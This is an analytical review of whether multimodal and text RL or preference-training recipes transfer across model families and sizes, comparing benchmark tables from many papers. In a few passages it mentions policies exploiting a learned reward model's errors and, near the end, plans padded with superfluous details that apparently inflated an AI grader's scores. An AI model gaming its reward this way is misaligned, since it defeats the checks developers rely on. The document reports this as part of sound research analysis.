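with $b = 0.05$. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, a token with $g_t = 1$ gets a weight of 0.93 and one with $g_t = 0$ gets 0.047. These weights multiply the ordinary GRPO update, and the rewards don't change. Since the method compares tokens only with others in the same answer, it needs no scale fitted to a particular backbone, which is some reason to expect it to transfer.

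The main competing method, VPPO, also favours image-dependent tokens but applies its updates only to a selected subset. The table gives average scores over seven reasoning benchmarks.

| Backbone | Untrained | GRPO | VPPO | RVCO | RVCO's lead over VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 52.6 | 59.2 | 65.7 | 66.8 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | not given | 57.2 | 64.0 | 65.1 | 1.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | not given | 56.2 | 62.2 | 63.3 | 1.1 |
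| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | not given | 54.1 | 59.4 | 60.4 | 1.0 |

RVCO's lead over VPPO is small but stable, with higher scores in 27 of the 28 comparisons on individual benchmarks. Much of the lead comes from MMMU-Pro, a set of exam questions from many subjects, where RVCO leads by 3.0 to 3.4 points. On the other six benchmarks, its lead averages 0.6 to 0.9 points. The paper gives one score for each cell and doesn't report the spread over repeated runs.

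For these benchmarks, the paper reports the gain over the untrained model only for Qwen3-VL-8B, where RVCO gains 14.2 points and VPPO gains 13.1. For the other three backbones, RVCO does slightly better than VPPO, but we can't tell how much the training helped. We can't work this out from RVCO's lead over GRPO either, because GRPO can make a model worse. On five tests of general visual questions and documents, GRPO lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 71.8 to 71.4, while RVCO raised it to 74.4, which is 3.0 points above GRPO but 2.6 above the untrained model.

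Qiu and colleagues' scores are also hard to reconcile with their stated metric, the share of questions for which at least one of eight sampled answers is correct. MMMU-Pro questions have up to ten options, and eight independent random guesses among ten would include the right one 57% of the time, but the untrained Qwen3-VL-8B scores 33.7. Either its eight answers are nearly always the same or the scores are averages over the eight answers. The difference matters because a model can become more likely to succeed at least once in eight tries without its single answers becoming more reliable.

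Differences in tuning are less likely to affect RVCO's comparison across model families than the one in *MM-RLHF*. Qiu and colleagues varied RVCO's three main settings on Qwen3-VL-8B and describe no retuning for the other families. The training does adapt to each model in one way, by discarding any group of eight answers that are all right or all wrong, so strong and weak models can learn from different questions.

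The more detailed experiments use only Qwen models, mainly Qwen3-VL-8B. Removing the guaranteed minimum weight lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's average from 66.8 to 63.0, below VPPO. Replacing the fixed budget with weights that average 1 lowered it to 64.2, but this also made every weight two and a half times larger, which could explain part of the drop. It is unknown whether the same components matter for InternVL or Llama, because those backbones were trained only with the complete method.

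Qiu and colleagues also randomly flipped 10% of the correctness labels used as rewards, and RVCO's lead over VPPO grew from 1.1 to 2.2 points. This is encouraging for checks that make random errors, but a learned reward model's errors are seldom random, and a policy can learn to exploit them. With 40% of the patches in the test images corrupted, RVCO scored 56.3 and VPPO 52.5. RVCO's extra pass over each answer added about 4% to training time. Qiu and colleagues leave preference-based rewards for future work, so their cross-family results are evidence about a training algorithm, not about RLHF.

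### Preference data on another backbone

*MM-RLHF* had no arm in which InternVL trained on comparisons of its own answers. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) comes closer to that design, building preference pairs from the answers of a LLaVA model and of a Qwen model, then training each model by DPO on each set. A model's own pairs tended to work best, but the other model's pairs still gave better results than no DPO training. Qwen's pairs improved LLaVA more on the paper's target measure than LLaVA's pairs improved Qwen. However, they also made LLaVA worse at recognizing what is in an image, while Qwen largely kept that ability after training on LLaVA's pairs.

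Reused data can also do harm. *Instruction-Oriented Preference Alignment for Enhancing Multi-Modal Comprehension Capability of MLLMs* (2025) built its pairs mainly with Qwen2-VL-7B, and training LLaVA-1.5-7B directly on them made that model worse. The paper conjectures that LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder, limited to images of 336 by 336 pixels, could not make out the details the answers described. After all samples with answers longer than 150 words were removed, the same training gave moderate gains on tests of hallucination and general understanding.

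The conjecture is plausible. If LLaVA's encoder blurs a street sign beyond recognition, training on an answer that mentions the sign rewards LLaVA for inventing details. But the filter doesn't test this explanation, because it removes long answers whatever they describe. Long answers in Qwen's style may have been improbable under LLaVA, a language problem that would exist even with a perfect encoder. Filtering answers by the size of the image details they describe, while holding answer length constant, would help distinguish the two explanations.

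VLFeedback, the set of GPT-4V judgements used to train Silkie, covers 82,400 instructions, and different teams have tested it on different backbones. Li, Xie and colleagues (2024) found in *VLFeedback* that GPT-4V agreed with human annotators on 76% of a sample of comparisons, as often as the humans agreed with one another. DPO on this data improved Qwen-VL-Chat on all the benchmarks they used, and raised its MME scores by 6.9% for perception and 9.5% for cognition.

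The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B are mixed. The instruction-oriented alignment paper reports that VLFeedback data improved its scores on two benchmarks but lowered its score by 10 points on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if particular objects are in a picture. In the *RLAIF-V* comparison (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), VLFeedback data reduced the share of its image descriptions with invented objects from 54.5% to 37.9%, but its accuracy on another hallucination test, AMBER, fell from 73.5% to 72.8%. The difference from Qwen-VL-Chat could lie in the tests rather than in how well the data suits each model, because Li and colleagues didn't report POPE or AMBER for Qwen-VL-Chat in their main comparison.

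Good preference data takes more than answers from a strong model. Li and colleagues also trained Qwen-VL-Chat on pairs that always treated GPT-4V's answer as the better one, regardless of its rating. Qwen-VL-Chat's perception score on MME fell from 1,439 to 1,210, whereas training on the rated pairs had raised it to 1,540.

*RLAIF-V* avoids the mismatch by having each policy write its own answers. A language model splits each answer into separate claims, such as "the clock reads around 11:20", and a labeller VLM answers a yes-or-no question about each claim. The answer with fewer rejected claims becomes the preferred one in a DPO pair. After each round of training, the updated policy writes new answers. Both answers in a pair come from the same policy under the same conditions, so they differ little in style. Without that precaution, 25.7% of descriptions contained invented objects, compared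 with 10.1% with it.

Yu and colleagues ran this recipe on LLaVA 1.5 7B, with the larger LLaVA-NeXT 34B as labeller, and on OmniLMM 12B, which labelled its own answers. They collected new comparisons for each backbone, so this tests whether the recipe transfers.

| Share of answers with hallucinations (%) | LLaVA 1.5 7B | OmniLMM 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench (image descriptions) | 54.5 → 10.5 | 19.4 → 4.5 |
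| MHumanEval (judged by people) | 67.1 → 44.5 | 52.7 → 35.6 |
| MMHal-Bench (short questions) | 63.5 → 32.3 | 36.5 → 32.3 |

On the first benchmark, LLaVA's improvement is three times OmniLMM's in percentage points (44 against 15) but nearly the same in relative terms (81% against 77%). The relative reductions on MHumanEval are also close, at 34% and 32%. On MMHal-Bench, however, LLaVA's rate halves while OmniLMM's drops by only a ninth. The recipe helped both models, but how evenly depends on the benchmark and on whether the improvement is measured in percentage points or relative terms. The labeller also changed along with the backbone, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

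One experiment in *MM-RLHF* appears to contradict the idea that a model's own answers make the best training data, but it changed both where the answers came from and how they were ranked. Zhang and colleagues had LLaVA-OV-7B write eight answers to each question, ranked them with reward models and trained on the resulting pairs. The model improved far less than it did when trained on other models' answers ranked by humans. On hard multiple-choice questions, it sometimes gave a wrong answer all eight times, so there was no correct answer to prefer. Having humans rank LLaVA-OV-7B's own answers would have helped separate the two effects.

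*VaPR* (2025) reuses the same 30,000 samples to train six backbones by DPO, two sizes each of LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL. It compares each with a copy that received ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the same data. If imitating the preferred answers helps as much as DPO does, the benefit comes from the answers rather than the comparisons. This control matters because in *VLFeedback*, imitating GPT-4V's answers raised Qwen-VL-Chat's perception score to 1,583, more than preference training did.

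None of these re-runs uses a reward model trained on comparisons to score the policy's new answers throughout training on three or more families. *MM-RLHF* uses its reward model to weight fixed pairs of answers, *RLAIF-V* uses a general VLM as judge, and RVCO checks answers against an answer key. The evidence that the full pipeline, which began with LLaVA-RLHF, transfers across families is therefore much weaker than a reader might expect from the number of multi-backbone papers.

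### What limits re-runs

A single backbone on which a recipe does harm is enough to refute a claim that it works on any VLM. Successes are weaker evidence. A recipe that fails on one family in three would still pass three independent tests 30% of the time, since $(2/3)^3 \approx 0.30$. At the usual 95% level, three successes out of three are consistent with a true success rate as low as 37%, and ten out of ten with a rate as low as 74%.

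The backbones are related, so they aren't the independent draws from the population of models that this arithmetic assumes. Qiu and colleagues count four families, but Qwen3-VL and Qwen2.5-VL are two generations from one developer. InternVL3-8B has a different developer and vision encoder but uses a Qwen2.5 language model. Only Llama-3.2-Vision has a non-Qwen language model, and it also takes in the image differently, through extra attention layers like Flamingo's. RVCO's 1.0-point lead on Llama-3.2-Vision is therefore the most informative number in the comparison.

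*MM-RLHF* has a more severe version of the same problem. LLaVA-OV-0.5B and InternVL2-1B both use Qwen2-0.5B as their language model, and Zhang and colleagues froze the vision encoder during training, so most of the weights they updated in these two small models came from the same release. This shared ancestry matters because language models from one lineage may share quirks that reward training can exploit. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, raised a Qwen model's mathematics scores with random rewards, so a method could in principle succeed on several "families" by drawing on something from Qwen's pretraining.

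Tuning the settings for each model can bias the results. If 25 combinations of settings are equally good and scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of half a point, the best of the 25 will look about one point better than the average by chance. Many of the gains in the *MM-RLHF* table are smaller than that. Choosing the settings on separate data removes this bias, but the result still isn't evidence that fixed settings transfer. Using fixed settings can also bias the comparison. If a lab develops its settings on Qwen and applies them unchanged to InternVL, a poor result may mean only that the learning rate was wrong.

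Re-runs are also hard to interpret if something else changes along with the family. *Data-DPO* (2026), which uses preference optimization to select training data and isn't an RLHF method, claims good generalization across target models based on two further tests. The method beat random selection by 2.3 to 8.6 points both with LLaVA-v1.5-13B on the Vision-Flan dataset and with Qwen2-VL-2B on LLaVA-CoT. This is encouraging, but family, size and dataset all differ between the two tests, so any of them could explain a difference in the gains.

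Some re-runs are never published. The failure on LLaVA-1.5-7B was published in a paper that had found a filter to fix it. If a method helps on half of all model families and a lab tries six, it will see about three successes. If the lab's paper reports only those three, readers can't tell its results table from one for a method that works on every family.

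## The same recipe run on different model sizes

Developers often release a model in several sizes, and a lab can run the same recipe on each. This tests the effect of size better than comparing a 7B LLaVA with a 38B InternVL, because models in one release share a developer, have nearly the same pretraining data and usually pass images to the language model in the same way. If the recipe's gain differs between them, size is a plausible cause.

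Model size isn't the only possible explanation for different results, because small models often have a different training history. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes four stages of post-training for the flagship text models. The smaller ones were trained by distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, using a tenth of the GPU hours. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* also describes a distillation phase just before reinforcement learning. A small model that has already copied a larger model's reasoning starts reinforcement learning with a higher success rate than its size alone would give it, which changes how much it can gain.

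The training questions are another problem, because a fixed set is harder for small models and a set filtered for each model changes with model size.

Size is ambiguous for mixture-of-experts models because they use only some of their parameters for each token, whereas dense models use all of them. InternVL3.5-30B-A3B, for example, has 30.8 billion parameters but activates about 3 billion per token, so it could be compared with either a 4B model or a 38B one.

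### InternVL3.5 from 1B to 241B

*InternVL3.5* (Wang, Gao et al., 2025) reports scores before and after each reinforcement learning stage for eight models, all with Qwen3 language models. These models start from Qwen's base models, which come before the distillation described above, so distillation does not confound these results.

The offline stage trains on about 200,000 pairs of stored answers, combining DPO with a term that rates each answer on its own and an ordinary imitation term. The online stage uses GSPO, a relative of GRPO, on about 70,000 questions. Many come from the offline data, from which the team kept questions whose stored answers were correct between 20% and 80% of the time. Because this filter used stored answers rather than each model's own, the 1B and 241B models apparently trained on the same questions. Selecting by accuracy also implies that the answers can be checked,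 so this is evidence about training on verifiable tasks more than about RLHF.

The table shows averages over seven multimodal reasoning and mathematics benchmarks. The last column is the total gain divided by the errors that remained after supervised fine-tuning.

| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | Gain from offline stage | Gain from online stage | Total gain (points) | Share of errors removed |
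|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 25.7 | 3.4 | 4.7 | 8.1 | 11% |
| 2B | 38.5 | 2.6 | 9.6 | 12.2 | 20% |
| 4B | 49.4 | 2.9 | 5.1 | 8.0 | 16% |
| 8B | 53.6 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 6.7 | 14% |
| 14B | 54.9 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 7.1 | 16% |
| 30B-A3B | 52.7 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 6.3 | 13% |
| 38B | 57.7 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 8.3 | 20% |
| 241B-A28B | 60.4 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 16% |

The two stages together raised 55 of the 56 individual scores, which is strong evidence that the recipe helps at every size in this family. From 4B upwards, the gains show no clear trend with size, whether measured in points or as a share of errors, so the results are not evidence that larger models gain more. Wang, Gao and colleagues call the method scalable, which is fair if they mean it keeps working as models grow.

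The 2B model is the outlier. Its score on WeMath, one of the mathematics benchmarks, rose by 20.4 points in the online stage alone. With one training run per size, it's hard to tell whether the 2B size is especially well suited to these questions or the result was due to chance.

The 38B model's gain is also hard to interpret because size, encoder and design all change within three rows of the table. Its vision encoder has 5.5 billion parameters, compared with 0.3 billion in all the smaller models in the table. The 241B model also has the large encoder and gained less, but it is a mixture-of-experts model.

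The online stage gained more than the offline stage at seven of the eight sizes, though it lowered the score on LogicVista, a test of logical reasoning, at five sizes. At 8B, the online stage took about 5,500 GPU hours, compared with about 300 for the offline stage. Online training alone gained 3.7 points at 8B after one pass through the data and 4.6 after two, while the two stages together gained 6.7. The team reports this comparison only at 8B, so we don't know what the online stage would have gained by itself at other sizes.

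### Points or share of errors

Whether gains shrink as models get larger can depend on how the gains are measured. The 1B model gained more points than the 241B model (8.1 against 6.5), but its error rate fell by a smaller proportion (11% against 16%).

Neither unit is neutral. With a right-or-wrong reward, the KL-regularized optimum multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same factor $m$ for every starting model. If a model starts with success rate $p$ on a question, the share of its errors that disappears at the optimum is

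$$\frac{(m-1)\,p}{1+(m-1)\,p}$$

The share of errors removed rises with $p$. Take $m = 7.4$, as in the earlier example with $\beta = 0.5$. A model that starts at 40% gains 43 points and makes 72% fewer errors, while one that starts at 95% gains only 4 points but makes 86% fewer errors. The training worked equally well on both, but it looks better on the weaker model when measured in points and on the stronger model when measured by the share of errors removed. Wang, Gao and colleagues used no KL penalty against a reference model in the online stage, so the formula doesn't predict their results, but it shows why a paper should report the starting scores and both measures.

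### Two very large Qwen models

The other detailed comparison that goes above 100 billion parameters is *HopChain* (2026), in which Wang, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, both mixture-of-experts models, with verifiable rewards. Their method generates training questions in which each step depends on the one before. In one question, the model must count a toy sheep's eyes, find a doll to its right, read a word on the paper in front of a second doll, and combine the results into a number. The team kept a question only if four annotators independently reached the same answer.

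Each model trained once on the original data, mostly mathematics, and once on that data plus 6,000 to 8,000 HopChain questions. These are the averages over all 24 benchmarks:

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Original data | Original data plus HopChain | Total gain (points) | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35B-A3B | 66.0 | 69.5 | 70.8 | 4.8 | 14% |
| 397B-A17B | 71.3 | 74.1 | 75.1 | 3.8 | 13% |

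The larger model gained a fifth fewer points than the smaller one, but its errors fell by nearly the same percentage. Most of the gain at both sizes came from the original data. HopChain added 1.3 points at 35B and 1.0 at 397B, and raised 20 of the 24 scores on each model.

The averages don't show that the model that gained more differed by benchmark. On MathVision, a mathematics benchmark, the 35B model rose from 62.0 to 76.1 and the 397B model from 77.4 to 83.7, so the smaller model gained more in both absolute and relative terms. On BabyVision, a visual test on which both models started below 20, the smaller model gained 7.7 points and the larger one 15.2. These results fit the prediction that larger models gain more on hard questions and less on easy ones, but two benchmarks picked from 24 can't confirm it.

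The HopChain questions were suitably difficult for both models. When Wang, Liu and colleagues sampled eight answers to each question, each model gave both right and wrong answers to more than half of the questions, and group-based training needs that mix. This was partly because the team removed questions that were too easy for the model being trained, so the two models trained on different selections of questions. Their batch sizes and numbers of training steps also differed.

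One control suggests that the extra gain doesn't come merely from having more questions. The 35B model averaged 68.5 on five benchmarks after training on the original data, and 70.4 with the full HopChain questions added. When the added questions were cut to the second half of their steps, it averaged 66.7, and when they were cut to the final step, 64.3, both lower than with no added questions. The team ran this control only on the smaller model.

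### What runs at 3B and 7B can support

Shu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SAIL-RL*, draw a much broader conclusion from a much shorter ladder. Their reward has four parts. One checks the final answer and one checks the format. For the other two, another AI model judges whether the reasoning is sound and whether the question needed long reasoning in the first place. The reward is

$$R = 0.9\,(R_{\text{judge}} \cdot R_{\text{think}} \cdot R_{\text{answer}}) + 0.1\,R_{\text{format}}$$

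where $R_{\text{judge}}$ is 1 if the model was right about whether to reason at length, and 0 otherwise. Because the main parts multiply, a right answer with worthless reasoning earns almost nothing. This is online training with a mix of answer checks and AI judgement, and it involves no reward model trained on human comparisons.

The team ran its main experiments on SAIL-VL2, its own VLM, then repeated the training on Qwen2.5-VL at two sizes. Each cell below gives the baseline score, the score after training with the answer reward alone, and the score with the full method.

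| Backbone | MathVision | LogicVista | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 18.1 → 25.2 → 27.3 | 36.0 → 41.2 → 42.9 | 48.1 → 49.2 → 51.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 25.4 → 27.1 → 30.2 | 47.9 → 51.7 → 53.4 | 58.1 → 61.2 → 63.1 |

Shu and colleagues conclude from their results, including a rise from 25.4 to 30.2 on MathVision, that the method is "not simply overfitted to a specific architecture" but "a general and robust paradigm".

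The first claim is reasonable if it means only that the method works on more than one model. SAIL-VL2 and Qwen2.5-VL come from different developers and have different vision encoders, but SAIL-VL2 uses a Qwen3 language model, so every backbone in the paper has a Qwen language model. None is larger than 8B. (The abstract gives the SAIL-VL2 sizes as 4B and 8B, but the results tables list 2B and 8B.) To support "general and robust", the paper would need results on at least one backbone with an unrelated language model, and preferably a much larger one. It would be more accurate to say that the method improved three benchmarks on two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, after the team developed it on another VLM with a Qwen language model.

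The size of the improvement also depends on the baseline. The paper calls its baseline "SFT", but all three 3B scores and two of the three 7B scores match those it gives elsewhere for the released Qwen models. The third 7B baseline is unclear because the paper gives Qwen2.5-VL-7B an MMMU score of 58.1 in one table and 50.3 in another. The full recipe fine-tunes a model on 400,000 examples of long reasoning before reinforcement learning starts. On SAIL-VL2-8B, that step alone raised MathVision from 27.6 to 39.7, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 49.4. If the Qwen runs included the same step, part of the 7B model's rise on MathVision from 25.4 to 30.2 comes from imitating a teacher. The answer-only run is a better baseline for measuring what the new rewards add, and compared with that run, the 7B model gains 3.1 points on MathVision rather than 4.8.

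The new rewards added an average of 2.1 points over answer-only training at 3B and 2.2 at 7B, so there is no sign of a size effect. On SAIL-VL2, where the scores before and after reinforcement learning are clearer, the larger model gained more. The average over six reasoning benchmarks rose by 5.5 points at 2B and 7.2 at 8B, which is 9% and 15% of the errors each model made before reinforcement learning.

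Shu and colleagues also replaced the AI judge while training the same 8B model. The final MathVision score was 49.7 with GPT-5 as judge, 49.4 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 48.4 with the open model Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Training with the answer reward alone had already reached 47.3, so the judge-based rewards added 2.1 points with Gemini and 1.1 with Qwen. On LogicVista they added 2.4 and 1.3. Switching from Gemini to the open judge therefore removed nearly half of the gain from the judge-based rewards, though these small differences are uncertain because they come from single runs. Shu and colleagues describe the method as robust to the choice of judge, and the differences do look negligible compared with the improvement over the 27.6 baseline.

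### Do gains shrink or grow?

Other comparisons across a few model sizes, all using verifiable rewards, give mixed results on how gains change with model size. *SPHINX* (2025), which trains VLMs on synthetic visual puzzles, reports average gains on outside benchmarks of 2.8 points for Qwen3-VL-4B and 2.4 for the 8B model, and leaves larger models as an open question. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) describes the relative improvements on map-reading tasks as stable across Qwen models of 3B, 4B and 8B. This range is too narrow to support the paper's conclusion that the gains generalize across scales.

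*SSL4RL* (2025) trains models on puzzles made from the images themselves, such as putting shuffled pieces back in order. The gains were smaller on Qwen2.5-VL-7B than on the 3B model, and the paper suggests that the puzzles were too easy for the larger one. This is plausible, because training stalls when every answer in a group gets the same reward. However, making two of the puzzles harder with a 5×5 grid brought no significant improvement, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation.

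In one text-only study, gains grow with model size. *Composition-RL* (2026) combines existing problems into harder ones and reports average gains of 3.3 points at 4B, 3.7 at 8B, 4.3 at 14B and 10.5 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Some rise makes sense because harder problems should favour stronger models, but it is only one point among the dense models. The large jump coincides with the switch to a mixture-of-experts model, which still ended up behind the 14B model. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) finds that larger text models learn more from the same data and compute, though the advantage levels off as size increases.

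These results are compatible if the recipe's effect depends mainly on how well the questions match the model's ability. *MM-RLHF* notes that small models struggle to improve themselves.

### When the gain changes in kind

Two models can also gain for different reasons, as *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* shows in an unusually well-controlled comparison of model sizes. It joined Qwen3 text models of 4B, 8B, 14B and 32B to the same vision encoder and trained only the small connector, with the same data and settings throughout. For reinforcement learning, it used mathematics problems turned into images. Half of the reward was for a correct answer, and the other half was for using the required format and writing some reasoning.

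| Language model | MMMU-Pro before | MMMU-Pro after | Answers with any reasoning, before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 26.5 | 31.9 | 19% |
| 8B | 35.6 | 41.3 | 26% |
| 14B | 44.5 | 45.3 | 81% |
| 32B | 44.4 | 43.4 | 62% |

The gains from reinforcement learning drop off between 8B and 14B, and the last column suggests that the supervised data explains why. Every supervised example had an empty reasoning section, which trained the connector to make the language model answer immediately. When prompted to reason, the two larger models still did so in most of their answers, but the smaller ones mostly didn't until after reinforcement learning. The gains at 4B and 8B would then come largely from undoing damage from the supervised stage, and a lab with different supervised data might see no such drop-off.

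The gains in training reward were even more uneven. Reward started at zero for the 4B model and 0.72 for the 32B model, and all four models finished within 0.14 of one another. The 4B model therefore gained at least 0.66 and the 32B model only about 0.08. Measuring transfer by the rise in reward would greatly overstate how much more the small model improved.

Side effects may also be worse in larger models. In text-only experiments, *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) finds that negative interference, in which learning to solve some problems makes a model worse at others, was more severe in Qwen2.5-Math-7B than in the 1.5B version. After GRPO, when each model had many attempts at every problem, the 7B model could solve fewer of them than the 1.5B one. An average score based on single answers would not show this, or whether a 3B and a 7B model get the same share of their gains from the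 images.

### Above 30 billion parameters

There is very little independent evidence for models above about 30 billion parameters. The InternVL team produced the results for InternVL3.5 at 30B, 38B and 241B, and most of the HopChain team works at Alibaba, which develops Qwen. Their numbers may well be right, but developers choose which experiments to publish, and outsiders can't easily repeat a run on a 397B model, particularly one that used internal versions of the training data, as HopChain's did.

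The outside evidence is thin and indirect. Qiu and colleagues ran RVCO at 4B, 8B and 32B, which only just reaches this range. *VL-Rethinker* adds only one model size, with a run on Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The vision-adapter study found no gain on MMMU-Pro at 32B, but it left the language model frozen. Its researchers also used reinforcement learning on connectors for 550B and 743B language models, but they published no scores from before that stage, so the gain cannot be calculated.

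For RLHF in the strict sense, the clearest size comparison is still Sun and colleagues' 2023 comparison of 7B and 13B LLaVA models.

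## One reward model used to train different models

A lab that reuses a reward model doesn't have to collect new comparisons. To test whether this works, a team can train different policies with the same reward model, or train the same policy with reward models from different families. The clearest experiment takes the second approach, with text models.

### One policy, seventeen reward models

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *REWARDBENCH 2*, a benchmark of 1,865 prompts. On most of them, a reward model must pick the one good answer out of four. The researchers tested whether a reward model's score on the benchmark predicts how useful it is in practice. For best-of-N sampling, the text model Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 answers to each question from seven standard tests, and each of 113 reward models picked the answer it scored highest. For training, the researchers ran PPO from the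 same Tulu model, using each of 17 reward models to supply the reward.

Benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the best-of-N results. The team used a fairly weak model to write the answers, because stronger ones got so many of their 16 answers right that the choice of reward model mattered much less. The correlation therefore applies to a model whose answers vary a lot in quality.

A reward model's benchmark score was a poor predictor of how much it improved the model trained with it. The Tulu model started with an average of 54.1 on nine tasks, and a version trained by DPO on the same kind of preference data scored 60.3. Training with nine reasonable reward models, all built from Tulu checkpoints and trained at least partly on Tulu's preference data, raised the average to between 59.5 and 60.7, although their benchmark scores ranged from about 50 to 69. Three reward models built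 from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores of the 17, but the best of them raised the Tulu model's average by only 2.3 points.

The table shows the reward models that the team trained at one learning rate, except for one that was deliberately made bad. Where a row covers two reward models, the table gives their scores as a range. The last two columns average over different sets of tasks, so they can't be compared with each other.

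| Reward model built from | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu SFT | Tulu | 59.1–60.0 | 53.0–53.6 | 59.5–60.3 |
| Tulu SFT | Skywork | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 71.9–72.9 | 55.7–56.4 | 54.5–55.8 |
| Llama Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |

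The second and last rows are the best comparison because the data, learning rate and number of epochs are the same and only the starting checkpoint differs. The Llama-based reward model was better at choosing among the Tulu model's answers, but training the Tulu model with it gave scores 3 to 4 points lower. This gap is unlikely to be noise alone, since reward models with the same listed settings differed by up to 1.3 points after PPO. Malik and colleagues reran training with the mismatched reward models and a weaker KL penalty, and the gap remained.

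The preference data also affected the gain. Reward models built from Tulu but trained only on Skywork's comparisons raised the policy's score by 3 to 4 points, about half to three-quarters of the usual gain. The team attributes the smaller gain to the mismatch between the prompts in those comparisons and the Tulu prompts used for PPO.

Across all 17 reward models, the best-of-N and PPO results in the paper's table have a correlation of about 0.85. But three of the 17 were deliberately trained on flipped preference labels, and without them the correlation is about −0.5. Best-of-N could identify a broken reward model here, but among the usable ones, those with better best-of-N results tended to give worse PPO results.

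Malik and colleagues conclude that a lab should apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to its own model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

### What the mismatch does and doesn't establish

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B SFT share a pretrained base, Llama 3.1 8B, and differ only in their later training. This fairly small difference was enough to remove most of the benefit. If the explanation is right, a reward model from another developer could do even worse.

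However, the experiment doesn't test that case. PPO is more complicated when the reward model has a different tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens), so the team used only reward models that share Tulu's. This excluded the Qwen-based reward models, although the team included them in the best-of-N test.

Only one policy was trained, so another possible explanation is that the Llama-based reward models work poorly for every policy because they have flaws that PPO can exploit. Training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct against both kinds of reward model would help to settle this. If the Llama-based ones did better there, the match between policy and reward model would be what matters. If they did badly again, the problem would probably be the reward models themselves.

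There is some evidence that reward models favour answers from their own model family. Malik and colleagues had reward models score answers from eight text models to 977 prompts. Those built from Llama, Tulu and Qwen each ranked their own family's answers slightly higher than other reward models did. The preference remained when the team separated the reward models by training data. A Llama-based reward model might therefore push a Tulu policy towards Llama's habits, though the experiment doesn't show that this held the scores down.

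The reward model's familiarity with the policy's answers isn't enough to explain the gap either. The reward model in the last row of the table was trained on Tulu's preference data, which includes answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT, but this didn't close the gap. Reward variance, which depends on both the policy and the reward model, is another possible explanation, but the paper doesn't report it for these runs.

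*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi et al., 2025) also found that later training changes how good a reward model a checkpoint makes. On the original RewardBench, reward models built from the Llama 3.1 8B base, Llama Instruct and Tulu SFT scored 72.9, 83.2 and 84.2, respectively. On RewardBench 2, with different training data, Llama Instruct scored 72.8 and Tulu SFT scored 68.2. Which checkpoint looks best therefore depends on the test and the training data, and RewardBench 2's ranking was wrong for PPO on Tulu.

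### A Qwen grader for Llama and Gemma

A study from December 2025 had more success across families. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained text models to write research plans. They used a language model to extract research goals from published papers, along with a rubric of ten requirements that a good plan for each goal should meet. A grader, Qwen3-30B-A3B, then checked each plan against the rubric. The reward was

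$$R = \frac{\text{rubric items satisfied}}{\text{rubric items}} - \mathbf{1}[\text{plan too long or wrongly formatted}]$$

A plan that meets six of the ten requirements scores 0.6, or −0.4 if it runs over 750 words. The grader gets the rubric and a reference solution, but the policy doesn't.

Training with the Qwen grader improved models from two other families. On plans for machine learning research, Llama-3.1-8B went from satisfying 4.9% of rubric items to 18.5%, and Gemma-3-4B from 12.0% to 16.7%, according to a jury of three larger AI models. The jury also compared the plans each model wrote before and after training. The win rates below are averages over the three judges.

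| Policy | Same family as the grader? | Average score before and after (out of 10) | Win rate against its starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Yes | 6.05 → 7.51 | 73% |
| Gemma-3-4B | No | 5.74 → 7.02 | 71% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 4.53 → 7.52 | 86% |

Qwen models had no clear advantage from being trained with a Qwen grader. Llama gained most, and Goel and colleagues explain that its plans were very vague at first and that training taught it to include details. Its large gain may therefore be due more to its starting point than to how well the Qwen grader suits it.

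This doesn't contradict the RewardBench 2 result, because the two rewards are of different kinds. Goel and colleagues prompted an ordinary language model to check specific requirements, using information that the policy lacked, rather than training a grader on preference comparisons. Checking whether a plan includes a control group is less subjective than choosing the better of two chat replies, so tendencies specific to the grader's model family are less able to affect the score. The result is good evidence that a rubric grader can work across families, but weaker evidence that a learned reward model can.

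Goel and colleagues also had to change their main recipe for other models. The recipe trains Qwen3-30B-A3B with a frozen copy of the policy as the grader. Early experiments showed that Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B were poor, lenient judges, so the team kept the Qwen grader for them. Reusing a capable grader from another family was better here than repeating the recipe with a weak one from the same family, although RewardBench 2 advises repeating the recipe for each new model.

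The team also needed an outside judge to decide when to stop training. When Qwen3-30B-A3B trained with a copy of itself as the grader, the grader's scores kept rising, but after about 120 steps the scores from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, stopped keeping pace. Later plans contained superfluous details that may have inflated the grader's scores. The team used Claude's scores on separate validation questions to choose the stopping point for every policy, which was 200 steps for Llama and 100 for Gemma. A lab that reused the grader without such a check could train past the point where the plans stop improving.

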